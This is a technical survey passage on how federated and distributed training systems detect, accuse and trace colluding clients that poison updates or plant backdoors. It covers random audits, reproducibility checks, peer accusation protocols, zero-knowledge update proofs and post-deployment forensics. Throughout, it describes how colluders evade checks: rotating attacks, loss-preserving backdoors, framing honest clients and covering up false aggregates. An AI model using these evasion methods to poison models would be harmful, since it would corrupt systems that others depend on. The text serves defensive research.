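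If the server underestimates the number of colluders under DRACO, they can win the vote and get honest clients accused. With s + 1 copies, the server settles every dispute by doing the computation itself, so additional colluders may escape detection but cannot make an honest client look guilty. This protection weakens when the server uses more copies to avoid recomputations, because it then rejects some answers only because too few clients reported them.

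### Random audits

Repeating every computation takes a lot of work, even with only s + 1 copies, so Gupta and Vaidya propose doing it only in randomly chosen rounds. After collecting the updates, the server audits the round with probability q. In an audit, it obtains s + 1 copies of each computation. If any copies differ, it gives the disputed work to s more clients and takes a majority vote among all 2s + 1 results. The server could also recompute the work itself.

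The audit begins after clients have sent their updates, so they can't behave well just for the test, as colluders could in FedGT's single test round.

If a client has probability q of being audited in each round and cheats with probability p, its chance of escaping detection for t rounds is at most (1 − qp)^t. At a 10% audit chance per round, a client that cheats 20 times escapes with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. After 44 false updates, the chance is below 1%. Pausing between attacks makes little difference, since a client that cheats with 50% probability in each of 40 rounds has a 13% chance of escaping.

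Colluders can protect one another by taking turns. If five colluders divide the 20 false updates equally and only one cheats in any round, the chance that the server catches none of them is still 12%. But each sends only four false updates, so each has a 66% chance of escaping. On average, the server would catch fewer than two of the five.

Random audits require much less computation than constant repetition. For two colluders and a 10% audit chance, the routine checks triple the work in one round out of ten, which adds 20% overall, compared with 200% for three copies in every round. Gupta and Vaidya's formula averages the efficiency of individual rounds instead of comparing total work, so its result of at least 92% makes the added work seem smaller than it is.

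However, most false updates reach the model before the server catches anyone. At a 10% audit chance, a client that keeps cheating sends an average of nine false updates before an audit catches one. Gupta and Vaidya argue that this does no lasting harm, because training converges from any starting point once the false updates stop. Their argument concerns the model's loss on its training data, and a backdoor could survive because it need not raise that loss.

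Gupta and Vaidya also suggest auditing more often when the loss is high. This makes sense for untargeted attacks, but a well-hidden backdoor would keep the loss low, so audits would be rare. Their suggestion to check outliers and clients with poor records more often could help, though small coordinated changes would evade the outlier test.

Audits can also deter cheating when clients are paid. If the server catches one false update in ten, cheating is unprofitable only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain from an undetected false update. All of this assumes that clients trust the server to audit them fairly. The next section covers audits without a trusted server.

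### Honest machines that disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that honest clients return exactly the same result, but real machines often do not. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently.

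An exact comparison can therefore lead to false accusations. Under DRACO, five honest clients with different GPUs might return five different answers, leaving no majority. In the interactive scheme, the server would recompute the disputed piece on its own machine and exclude an honest client whose hardware rounds differently. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that numerical stability is relevant but leave it out of their analysis.

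The same model can give different outputs for the same input depending on how many requests it processes together. *MarginGate* (2026) measured how often this happens in language models. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the next token (a word or part of one) changed 0.36% to 0.59% of the time, depending on the test. At a constant rate of 0.36%, about 84% of honest 500-token answers would differ from the reference somewhere, and a server that demanded exact matches would reject them.

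One remedy is to make honest machines agree exactly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with RepOps, a software library that performs additions in the same order on different GPUs. The paper combines RepOps with refereed delegation, in which a customer gives the same training job to several providers and a referee with little computing power settles any dispute. The customer is guaranteed the right result if at least one provider is honest.

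The dispute process resembles Hofmeister and colleagues' search, but it looks for the point in the computation where the results diverge rather than a disputed piece of data:

1. Each provider saves the state of the model at intervals during training and sends the referee a hash of each saved state.
2. The referee finds the first hashes that differ. The providers repeat that stretch of training with more frequent saves until the referee can identify a single training step.
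3. The providers send hashes for the individual operations within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. The referee checks whether both providers used the right operation and inputs. If they did, it repeats that single operation to see whose output is correct.

The last step needs about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. With 20 saved states at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training during a dispute.

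Fixing the order of operations is the main source of overhead. On an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, RepOps increased the training time of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 67%. On the older T4, the increase was 374%. Two providers using A100s would therefore together do about 3.3 times the work of ordinary training. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

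RepOps works only when each provider uses a single GPU, and it currently supports only 32-bit numbers. Large models usually train on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers to save memory, so exact repetition is not yet practical for many of the runs where paid participants might cheat. Refereed delegation also needs at least one honest provider. If every provider gives a different false answer, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one.

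### Allowing for small differences

The other remedy is to accept small differences and reject large ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) applies this to inference, running a finished model rather than training it. The provider records a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer for every 32 tokens it generates. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. Each fingerprint takes only 258 bytes.

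A verifier checks the work by running the same model on the complete text and comparing the resulting values with the fingerprint. Computers store each value as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents match.

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
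|---|---|
| Ran the right model, on the same or different GPUs | At most 20 |
| Ran the right model, with various implementations of its attention layers | At most 28 |
| Added hidden instructions to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in these tests. However, they chose the thresholds after analysing the same error statistics, so the results aren't an independent test of how well the thresholds would work on new hardware. The GPU tests used 400 prompts for text generation. Even with no errors in 400 independent checks, the actual rate of false accusations could be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence.

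They also describe how a customer could frame an honest provider by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, which make honest work fail the check. The check may also miss small changes to a model or prompt.

*DiFR* (2025) sets its threshold using honest results pooled from many GPUs and software implementations, and evaluates detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. It treats a provider as suspicious only if the provider's results differ from the reference more than the pooled honest results do, so it does not penalise a provider for matching the verifier unusually well.

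A 1% error rate may be acceptable for a single check, but if errors were independent, 63% of honest providers would fail at least one of 100 checks. Penalizing providers only after several failures would help with random errors, but a machine of a type missing from the baseline might fail every time.

### Checks in open training runs

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an open training project that used TOPLOC for reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Untrusted participants generated the attempts and attached fingerprints, which validators can check up to 100 times faster than participants can generate the text. Validators save more time by checking only a random sample of batches, and participants do not know in advance which ones. Valid batches earn rewards and invalid ones bring penalties.

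The validators also checked how participants chose each token. TOPLOC alone cannot detect a participant that writes the text with a cheaper model and uses the required model only to calculate the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues say detecting this would require inspecting how the tokens were chosen.

These fingerprints cover generated text, not training updates. Recomputing an update also doesn't reveal free-riders who copy someone else's correct work, because a correct copy passes the check. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) presents Gauntlet, a system that scores how useful each update is instead of repeating the work behind it. The project used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and anyone could contribute without registration or approval.

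Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet again for Covenant-72B. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of text. To save time, it tests only some participants this way in each round, and it keeps a long-term ranking to smooth out chance variation. It also runs quicker checks on all participants, such as whether each is working from the current model. The validator then selects the round's contributors and rescales their updates so that no update dominates because of its size.

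The validator also compares each update's effect on assigned and random text. A copied update should improve the model about equally on both, unless the copier and the original author had overlapping assignments. A copier would pass about half of these comparisons by chance, so a single result is poor evidence either way. The difference between copiers and honest participants should become clear over many rounds.

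A low score can also have an innocent cause, such as faulty equipment or a poor connection. Like contribution scores based on accuracy, Gauntlet can give a high score to a participant that plants a backdoor, so it is better suited to withholding pay for useless work than to proving sabotage.

Some models are too large for each participant to hold a full copy. In pipeline training, each participant runs a few layers and passes the results to the next participant. *SENTINEL* (2026) monitors these intermediate results and flags participants whose values depart from a running average. In experiments with hundreds of participants, it detected various attacks without repeating any training. But a departure from the average is only statistical evidence and doesn't prove that a participant sent false results.

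## Accusations between participants and how they are proved

In the audits described so far, a trusted server decides who cheated. Some training projects have no such server, because volunteers or companies pool their computers as equals. Others have a server that must not see the updates. In both cases, the participants have to check one another, and colluders can abuse the checks by accusing honest clients or vouching for their partners.

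### What an accusation procedure should guarantee

A sound procedure must never convict a client that followed the rules, and whenever a deviation does harm, it must convict at least one of the clients responsible. Both guarantees are needed, because a procedure could meet the first by convicting nobody or the second by convicting everybody. A procedure that meets both has a false accusation rate of zero, but it can still miss some colluders, because convicting one of five is enough.

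*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a general definition of accountability for protocols such as voting, auctions and contract signing, and proved that verifiability is a restricted form of it. *Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains that verifiability only lets people detect that a protocol has failed, while accountability also identifies the parties who caused the failure. Suppose five clients publish commitments to their updates and the server announces a total that doesn't match them. With verifiability alone, everyone can see that something is wrong, but not whether a client or the server is to blame. When Kuesters and colleagues applied their definition to existing protocols, they found that one was unusable in practice and proposed a fix.

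A client that catches a cheater in a random audit may have to convince people who did not see it happen. Cryptographers use the term covert security for protocols that catch cheaters only with some fixed probability, on the theory that the risk deters them. In 2012, Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi added public verifiability to this model, which means that a party that catches a cheater also obtains a certificate that convinces outsiders, and nobody can forge one to frame an honest party.

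### Checking updates without a trusted server

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents a training protocol for volunteers who do not trust one another. The protocol uses no server and assumes that all the training data is public and that fewer than half of the clients ("peers" in the paper) collude. Each client has a signing key, so nobody can impersonate it or alter its messages. If a client signs two contradictory messages, the others ban it.

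A round has five steps:

1. Each client computes an update on a batch of data that a public random seed determines, so anyone can repeat the computation.
2. It divides the update into as many parts as there are clients and publishes a hash of each part.
3. Each client collects one part from everybody, combines what it receives, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to the others. The combination rule, CenteredClip, limits how far any single update can pull the result.
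4. The clients jointly draw a random number, which selects one or more validators and the client that each will check.
5. Each validator recomputes the chosen client's update instead of computing one of its own for the next round.

As in the random audits described earlier, colluders learn who will be checked only when it is too late to change their updates, in this case because they have already published the hashes.

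Colluders also must not control the draw. Each client picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are out, the clients reveal their strings and combine them in a way that makes the result unpredictable if even one string was chosen honestly. A colluder that sees an unfavourable result coming could force a new draw by refusing to reveal its string, but the other clients would ban it.

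Validators may also be colluders, so a check exposes someone only if an honest validator is randomly assigned a cheating client. With 16 clients, 7 colluders who all cheat and one validator per round, the chance of this in a given round is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26%. If the colluders keep cheating in every round, removing all seven takes about 37 rounds on average, including ten for the last one. If only one of the seven cheats in a round, the chance falls to under 4%, though CenteredClip limits the damage a single client can do.

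### ACCUSE: everyone repeats the work

A validator that finds a discrepancy starts a procedure called ACCUSE. All the clients recompute the accused client's update and compare it with the published hashes. They ban the accused if the hashes don't match, and the accuser if the hashes do.

The rule deters false accusations because a colluder that accuses an honest client loses its own place and gains only a short delay while everyone repeats one computation. Seven colluders can therefore cause at most seven such delays. A colluder loses nothing by approving another colluder's false update without checking it, but validators are drawn at random, so colluders can't arrange to validate each other's updates.

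ACCUSE also covers clients that combine other clients' updates incorrectly. Suppose three clients send 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for one part of the model, and a fourth has to combine them, here by plain averaging for simplicity. The correct average is 0.2, and the clients' differences from it (0, −0.1 and 0.1) add up to zero. If the fourth client announces 0.5 instead, the differences are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to −0.9, so everyone can see that the average is wrong.

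A colluder among the three can hide this. If the client that sent 0.3 claims a difference of 0.7 instead of −0.2, the total returns to zero. The client that computed the average can detect the false claim because it holds the original 0.3, but it does not report it. If an honest validator later draws the client that made the claim, the validator recomputes the update and finds that the claim was false. The others then ban both clients, one for the false number and the other for covering it up.

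In a real model each difference is a long list of numbers, so to keep messages short, clients multiply it by a random list and publish only the total. They draw the random list after the hashes of the averages are published, so a cheater can't design an error that the check would miss.

### ELIMINATE: removing a client without proof

If client A sends client B nothing, or sends data that doesn't match the published hash, only B can see the violation, and B can't prove it to anyone else. For these cases the protocol has a second procedure, ELIMINATE, which lets any client remove any other without evidence but also removes the accuser.

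Each use removes at least one colluder if honest clients always follow the protocol. An honest client would use it only against a cheater, and a colluder that uses it against an honest client removes itself too. A colluder can't get several honest clients removed by sending many messages at once, because the clients process messages in a fixed order and ignore any that involve a client they have already banned.

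The worst case for 16 clients with 7 colluders is that every colluder leaves together with an honest client:

| Pairs removed | Honest clients left | Colluders left | Colluders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 44% |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 42% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The colluders' share falls with every pair removed, so they can't gain a majority this way. But the project keeps only 2 of its 16 clients and loses seven honest volunteers. If colluders started with 9 of the 16, the same procedure would remove all seven honest clients and leave only two colluders.

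The guarantee also fails if an honest client breaks the rules by accident. If a bad connection makes one honest client miss another's deadline, the pair may leave even though neither cheated. In the example, one such accident leaves 7 colluders among 14 clients, so honest clients are no longer a majority.

ELIMINATE keeps training going, but it is poor at identifying colluders. Each message shows at most that one of two clients broke the rules. Treating all 14 removed clients as colluders would catch all seven colluders but also accuse seven of the nine honest clients, a false accusation rate of 78%.

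### Tests with seven colluders among sixteen clients

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, 7 of them malicious. The malicious clients behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. The six attacks included reversed updates, swapped labels, updates delayed by 1,000 steps and "A little is enough".

The clients usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except "A little is enough", which required two validators (an eighth of the computing power). Defences that relied on a trusted server, including the median, failed against most attacks. Without an attack, the protocol changed the final accuracy by less than 1%.

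Another experiment trained a language model, ALBERT-large, with 7 malicious clients out of 16. Some attacks did considerable damage, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to reach the same level by training from scratch. The experiment left out three of the six attacks, two of them because they would have been hard for attackers to coordinate across real machines.

None of the six attacks planted a backdoor. In principle, validators would catch a client that tried to plant one, because adding triggered images to its batch would make it return the wrong update. But, as with random audits, the backdoor could remain in the model after the client is banned.

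Open projects also have to admit newcomers, so an attacker can register many fake clients. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest requiring a newcomer to compute updates honestly for many consecutive rounds before its updates count. An attacker's influence would then depend on its computing power rather than the number of clients it registers. They call this a heuristic, and an attacker with enough computers could still gain a majority.

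Because ACCUSE compares hashes exactly, an honest client whose machine rounds numbers differently could lose a dispute, and other clients might disagree about who lost. Verde avoids this problem and doesn't make every client recompute a whole update, but it needs a referee that everyone trusts.

### Proving that a hidden update follows a rule

When training data is private and secure aggregation hides the updates, clients cannot check another client's update by recomputing it. A client can still give a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update meets a published rule.

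*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) applies this to the size of updates. Each client sends a commitment to its update and a proof that the committed values stay within a limit. Adding the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the updates, so they work with secure aggregation. If a proof fails, the server can identify the client that sent it without seeing the update.

A limit on update size stops crude attacks. In the toy model from the introduction, the honest clients send between 0.1 and 0.3. With a limit of 0.5, a single client could no longer reverse the training by sending −1.8. But two colluders could each send −0.5 and pass the check. If the other three clients send 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is −0.08, and the parameter still moves the wrong way.

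Lycklama and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Without a limit on update size, one client could plant a backdoor in a single round by enlarging its update 30 to 100 times. A limit prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to it. It also stopped a client that attacked in every round, as long as the backdoor targeted common inputs, such as ordinary images of the digit 7.

The limit was much less effective when the backdoor targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style or aircraft in one airline's colours. Few honest clients have such images, so honest updates do little to correct the false answer. An attacker can therefore succeed with small updates that stay within the limit, so valid proofs do not show that a client is innocent.

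### How EIFFeL settles complaints

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider range of rules. The server can publish any test it can write as a series of additions and multiplications, such as a limit on an update's size or a comparison with a small clean data set. The clients verify one another's proofs under the server's supervision, and the system has to work even if some verifiers lie.

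Each client uses Shamir secret sharing to split its update and its proof into shares, one for every other client. With seven clients and at most one colluder, for example, a client with the secret value 5 picks a random line that has height 5 at position zero, such as 5 + 3x. It gives the other six clients the line's heights at positions 1 to 6, which are 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 23. Two clients could combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one client alone learns nothing about the secret from its point. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exact.) If one client later reports 12 instead of 11, the other points still lie on the same line, so the server can recover the right value.

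In general, if there are at most m colluders, recovering a secret takes m + 1 shares, so the colluders' own shares are never enough.

Every client also publishes a check string that lets the others test whether their shares are genuine. A client that receives a bad share flags the sender on a public log. Since colluders may raise false flags or send bad shares to only a few clients, the server applies three rules:

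- If m + 1 or more clients flag the same sender, the server marks the sender as malicious, because at least one of those clients is honest.
- If one client flags m + 1 or more others, the server marks that client as malicious, because at least one of its targets is honest.
- If between 1 and m clients flag a sender, the sender publishes the disputed shares and anyone can test them. If a share fails the test, the server marks the sender as malicious. If it passes, the client that complained has to use the published share.

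Suppose four colluders among 16 clients all flag the same honest client. The client publishes the four disputed shares, which pass the test, so it remains a participant. The colluders learn nothing new, because they already held those shares and need a fifth to recover the update.

Once the clients hold valid shares, each client computes a short summary of its part of every proof, and the server combines the summaries. The server rejects any update whose proof fails and any client that withholds its summaries. Because the summaries are on the public log, an honest client that the server rejects can use them to show that its proof passed, and everyone then stops the round.

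Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts every honest client's update and rejects updates that break the rule, except with negligible probability. The proof holds only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. With 16 clients the maximum is four, so EIFFeL's guarantee would not cover the seven colluders in the earlier example. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, a round took 2.4 seconds for a small model trained on handwritten digits, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack.

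EIFFeL treats false accusations more leniently than ACCUSE. A colluder can raise up to m false flags without penalty, and one that reports a false summary for another client's proof may also go unidentified. These lies don't change the result, so the system still meets the requirement that every harmful deviation, meaning one that breaks the published rule, leads to someone's conviction.

The guarantee for honest clients also depends on defining an honest client as one that follows the procedure and whose update satisfies the rule. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a client can test its own update in advance and has no reason to take part if the update fails. If the rule limits an update's size, any client can comply by shrinking its update. But if the rule checks an update's direction against a clean data set, a hospital with unusual patients may be unable to comply without misrepresenting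 its data. The proof would then correctly show that the hospital broke the rule, even though the fault was in the rule.

### SMTFL: scores instead of proofs

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *SMTFL* that EIFFeL takes too much computation and communication. They also say that EIFFeL can't locate malicious clients, although it publishes a list of the clients it rejects. Their own system combines hidden updates with a simple scoring method.

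The clients form new groups of three in every round. One member splits its update into two random pieces and gives one to each of the others. Those two add their own updates, and the server receives only the group's sum. The server would need help from both other members to uncover a member's update.

The server then measures how the group's sum changes the model's accuracy. All three members lose a point if accuracy falls by more than a set margin and gain one if it rises by more than that margin. A client that loses too many points must leave. This resembles Quality Inference, except that the server forms the groups on purpose.

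Zhao and colleagues tested the system with 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious, on four image data sets, including EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters. The next table shows the false accusation rate for three thresholds. A higher threshold lets a client lose more points before it has to leave.

| Threshold | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.08% | 10.62% | 10.62% | 0.88% |
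| 6 | 0% | 3.54% | 4.42% | 0% |
| 9 | 1.77% | 0% | 0.88% | 1.77% |

The system found every malicious client at all three thresholds, except on CIFAR-10, where it missed 5% at a threshold of 4 and 2.7% at 9. There were 113 honest clients, so a removal rate of 10.62% means that 12 of them were removed. A higher threshold protects honest clients but gives attackers more time. More honest clients were also removed when the data was strongly non-IID.

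These are good figures for a method that never sees individual updates, but the conditions made detection easier. The malicious clients attacked in every round, and the attacks visibly damaged accuracy in most settings. Colluders who took turns attacking would lose points more slowly, and they would lose none for a backdoor that left accuracy unchanged.

An outsider also cannot verify a low score as proof, because only the server made the measurements showing that groups containing the client tended to do badly. The system assumes that the server follows the procedure honestly, even if it tries to learn about the data.

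SMTFL does keep better evidence. When a group's sum lowers accuracy or leaves it nearly unchanged, the clients store the pieces of the group's updates in encrypted form. If enough clients cooperate (90 in the experiments), they can give the server the keys to a client's updates, but they do this only after the client is convicted, to remove its influence from the model. A misjudged honest client would therefore lose its privacy as well as its place in the training. Decrypting the updates before the verdict would allow a better judgement but would also expose clients that turn out to be innocent.

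### What a conviction proves

The verdicts in these systems differ in what they establish:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two contradictory signed messages | Someone with the client's key signed both | Who was using the key |
| An update that fails recomputation | The client did not return the right result | Whether the cause was sabotage or faulty equipment |
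| An ELIMINATE message | At least one of two clients broke the rules, barring accidents | Which one |
| A failed proof about a hidden update | The client did not show that its update met the rule | Whether the update was harmful |
| A low SMTFL score | The client's groups tended to lower accuracy | Whether the client was the cause |

The first row matters for hospitals and other known institutions. An intruder who takes over a hospital's system can sign messages with the hospital's key. The signature shows that the update came from that system, which may be enough reason to disconnect it, but doesn't show that anyone at the hospital approved the attack.

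None of this evidence reveals a client that poisons its private training data but otherwise follows the rules. A commitment to the training data could help show that the client used the same images and labels throughout, but not that the labels were correct.

The proofs also don't establish an agreement to collude. The strongest hint of one is the cover-up in ACCUSE, where one client announced a false average and another claimed a difference of exactly 0.7 to hide it. That number is hard to explain as an accident. But the second client could have calculated it from the other clients' published differences without contacting the first, and the first might have accepted it because a software fault had disabled its checks. The two keys might also belong to the same person, in which case there was no agreement between two people.

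## Tracing a failure of the deployed model back to clients

The methods so far mostly look for colluders during training. A well-hidden backdoor can evade all of them and be discovered only when the finished model produces a wrong output. The server then has only that output and whatever records it kept. Tracing the output back to its source is called poison forensics.

Defences used during training often don't remove the need to trace malicious clients after deployment. Jia and colleagues let 20 of 100 clients plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The backdoor worked on 68% of triggered images with plain averaging, but on 95% with a trimmed mean and 93% with the median, two rules meant to limit the harm. On MNIST, the same two rules cut the attack's success rate from 95% to about 1%, but a server can't tell in advance which result it will get.

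### Forensics for centralised training

The first tools of this kind were for ordinary training, where one party holds all the data. *Poison Forensics* (2022) traces a wrong answer to individual training examples. According to *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), *Poison Forensics* sorts the suspect examples into clusters and adjusts the model so that it approximately forgets one cluster. If the wrong answer doesn't change, the method rules out that cluster and continues with the rest.

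A second family of methods compares gradients. The gradient of a model's loss measures, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. TracInCP compares the gradient for the wrong answer with the gradient for each training example at several points during training. If the two gradients point the same way, training on that example pushed the model towards the wrong answer. GAS, a later version, compares only the directions of the gradients and ignores their sizes.

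In federated learning the server has no training examples to examine. It could remove one client's whole contribution from the model and check whether the answer changes, as the Camel system does for data owners who train a model jointly. But Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, even perfect removal fails completely once two owners hold copies of the same poison, which is the same weakness that leave-one-out has.

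FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, applies the gradient idea to clients' updates.

### From one wrong answer to a score for each client

During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates in some rounds, called checkpoints. Suppose someone later reports an input x, such as a picture of a green car, that the model misclassifies as y, "bird". The server measures this failure with the cross-entropy loss ℓ(x, y; w), which is small when a model with parameters w is confident that x is a bird. A successful attack lowers this loss during training, and FLForensics estimates how much each client contributed to the decrease.

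For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

ℓ(w(t+1)) ≈ ℓ(w(t)) + ∇ℓ(w(t)) · (w(t+1) − w(t))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. When the server adds these equations over all R rounds, the losses in between cancel out:

ℓ(w(0)) − ℓ(w(R)) ≈ −Σ ∇ℓ(w(t)) · (w(t+1) − w(t))

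To isolate client i, Jia and colleagues treat each round as if the server had applied only that client's update, so the step w(t+1) − w(t) becomes a(t) × g(i,t), the learning rate times the update. Keeping only the stored rounds in which the client took part gives its influence score:

s(i) = −Σ a(t) × ∇ℓ(w(t)) · g(i,t)

Suppose a model has two parameters, one stored round and a learning rate of 1, and the gradient is (−2, 1). A client that sends (0.3, −0.1) scores −(−0.6 − 0.1) = 0.7, so it pushed the model towards "bird". A client that sends (−0.1, 0.2) scores −(0.2 + 0.2) = −0.4 because it pushed the model away from "bird".

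The score measures how strongly a client's updates pushed the model toward the failure, whether or not the attack needed them. It can therefore expose colluders that leave-one-out misses because the attack still succeeds when any one of them is removed. It also needs no retraining. With 150 checkpoints, the server calculates 150 gradients and multiplies each by the stored updates.

In their experiments, Jia and colleagues first rescaled every update to the same length, so that the score depends on an update's direction and not its size. This probably helps explain why FLForensics made no errors in tests where colluders multiplied their updates by factors from 0.5 to 40.

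### Honest clients with many examples of the target label

Some honest clients also get high scores, so a high score alone does not identify a colluder. For example, a client whose data is mostly bird images will push the model towards answering "bird" for almost any input, including the green car.

FLForensics therefore calculates another score, s', in the same way but for an input x' that has nothing to do with the attack. The server can use a real picture of a bird or simply random pixels, and again measures the loss for the label "bird". The bird-rich client pushes towards "bird" here too. A colluder has taught the model to answer "bird" only when the trigger is present, so its score should be low. The three kinds of client should then look like this:

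| Client | s (reported input) | s' (unrelated input) |
|---|---|---|
| Colluder | High | Low |
| Honest, many examples of the target label | High | High |
| Honest, few examples of the target label | Low | Low |

Random pixels worked almost as well as real pictures in the experiments, which matters because a server may not have any real data of its own.

### From scores to accusations

The server turns the pairs of scores into a list of accused clients in four steps:

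1. It divides each score by the range of that score across all clients, so that neither s nor s' dominates, and groups similar clients with HDBSCAN. This clustering algorithm does not need to know the number of clusters in advance and can leave some clients out as outliers.
2. It keeps the clusters whose average s is positive as suspects.
3. It adds up s' over all clients in the suspect clusters and divides the total by their total s. This pooled ratio is the threshold.
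4. It accuses every suspect cluster whose own ratio of s' to s is no higher than the threshold, and every outlier whose individual ratio is no higher.

Suppose two suspect clusters are the same size. The colluders average (s, s') = (4, 1), and the honest clients with many examples of the target label average (3, 6). The pooled ratio s'/s is (1 + 6) / (4 + 3) = 1. Computed separately, the ratio is 0.25 for the colluders and 2 for the honest clients, so the server accuses only the colluders.

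The threshold adapts to the data, but this has a cost. If cluster j has n(j) clients with average scores s(j) and s'(j), the pooled ratio is

Σ n(j) × s'(j) / Σ n(j) × s(j) = Σ v(j) × [s'(j) / s(j)]

where v(j) is the cluster's share of the total s. Every s(j) is positive in a suspect cluster, so these shares are positive and add up to 1. The threshold is therefore a weighted average of the clusters' own ratios, and at least one cluster must be at or below it. Whenever a suspect cluster exists, the server accuses somebody.

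Suppose all the clients are honest and the model's error on the picture was an ordinary mistake. Two clusters of equal size average (3, 6) and (2, 5), with ratios of 2 and 2.5. The threshold is 11/5 = 2.2, so the server accuses the first cluster. If there were only one suspect cluster, its ratio would equal the threshold and the server would accuse all its members.

The same calculation can lead the server to clear colluders. Unless all the ratios are equal, at least one suspect cluster has a ratio above the average, and the server clears it. Suppose no honest cluster has a positive s, and the colluders form two clusters of equal size that average (4, 0.4) and (4, 1.2). Their ratios are 0.1 and 0.3, so the threshold is 0.2 and the server clears the second cluster, which contains half of the colluders. Colluders might cause this deliberately by mixing two versions of an attack.

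The published rule can also accuse honest outliers, because it doesn't require an outlier's s to be positive. For example, an honest outlier with scores of (−2, 3) pushed the model away from the wrong answer, but its ratio of −1.5 is below any positive threshold, so the server would accuse it.

### Checking the input first

To account for ordinary mistakes, Jia and colleagues check the reported input before accusing anyone. If s and s' are similar for every suspect cluster, the input behaves like an unrelated one, and there is no sign that a hidden attack caused the error. In practice, the server drops the case if the ratio of s to s' lies between 0.2 and 5 for every suspect cluster.

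This would clear the honest clients in the example, whose ratios are 2 and 2.5. It would also clear the colluders in the earlier example, because their ratio of 0.25 and the honest clients' ratio of 2 both fall within the range. The colluders would fail the check only if their average were more lopsided, such as (4, 0.5), which has a ratio of 0.125.

In a test with 50 attack inputs and 50 ordinary mistakes, the check classified 96% of the attack inputs and 98% of the ordinary mistakes correctly. The one ordinary mistake it misclassified would have led to accusations. Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 84%, so it misclassified about 1,600 of the 10,000 test images. At an error rate of 2%, the check would classify about 32 of those mistakes as attacks.

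The check also assumes that whoever reports the input is honest. Rose and colleagues point out that a malicious user could submit an input chosen to incriminate a particular data owner, and suggest cryptographic commitments as a safeguard. Jia and colleagues leave crafted inputs to future work.

### What the proofs assume

Jia and colleagues prove that a colluder's score s is at least as high as that of any honest client with few target-label examples, and that the gap s' − s is never larger for a colluder than for an honest client. If both clients have a positive s, the ratio s'/s is also no higher for the colluder.

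The proof defines a poisoning attack by two conditions that must hold in every stored round. Each colluder's update must lower the loss on the attacked input at least as much as any honest update does, and each honest update must lower the loss on the unrelated input at least as much as any colluder's does. If the loss is also close to linear for such small steps, the same inequalities hold for the products in the formula for s, and adding them up over the rounds gives the result.

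The proof depends mostly on this definition, which excludes a colluder that behaves honestly in even one stored round. It may also exclude a colluder that plants only part of a split backdoor, if that part has little effect without the others. The proof also uses the original updates, while the experiments rescaled them. It shows that the clients are put in the right order, but not that the clustering will divide them in the right place. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments for those cases.

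### Results on five data sets

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on four of the five data sets, and 40 clients, 8 of them malicious, on ImageNet-Fruits. All clients took part in every round, the malicious ones always attacked, and the server stored one round in ten. The three attacks were those on which FLDetector mostly failed. Each cell gives the false accusation rate, then the miss rate.

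| Data set | Scaling | A little is enough | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| MNIST | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Sentiment140 | 2.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 3.8%, 0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 3.1%, 12.5% |

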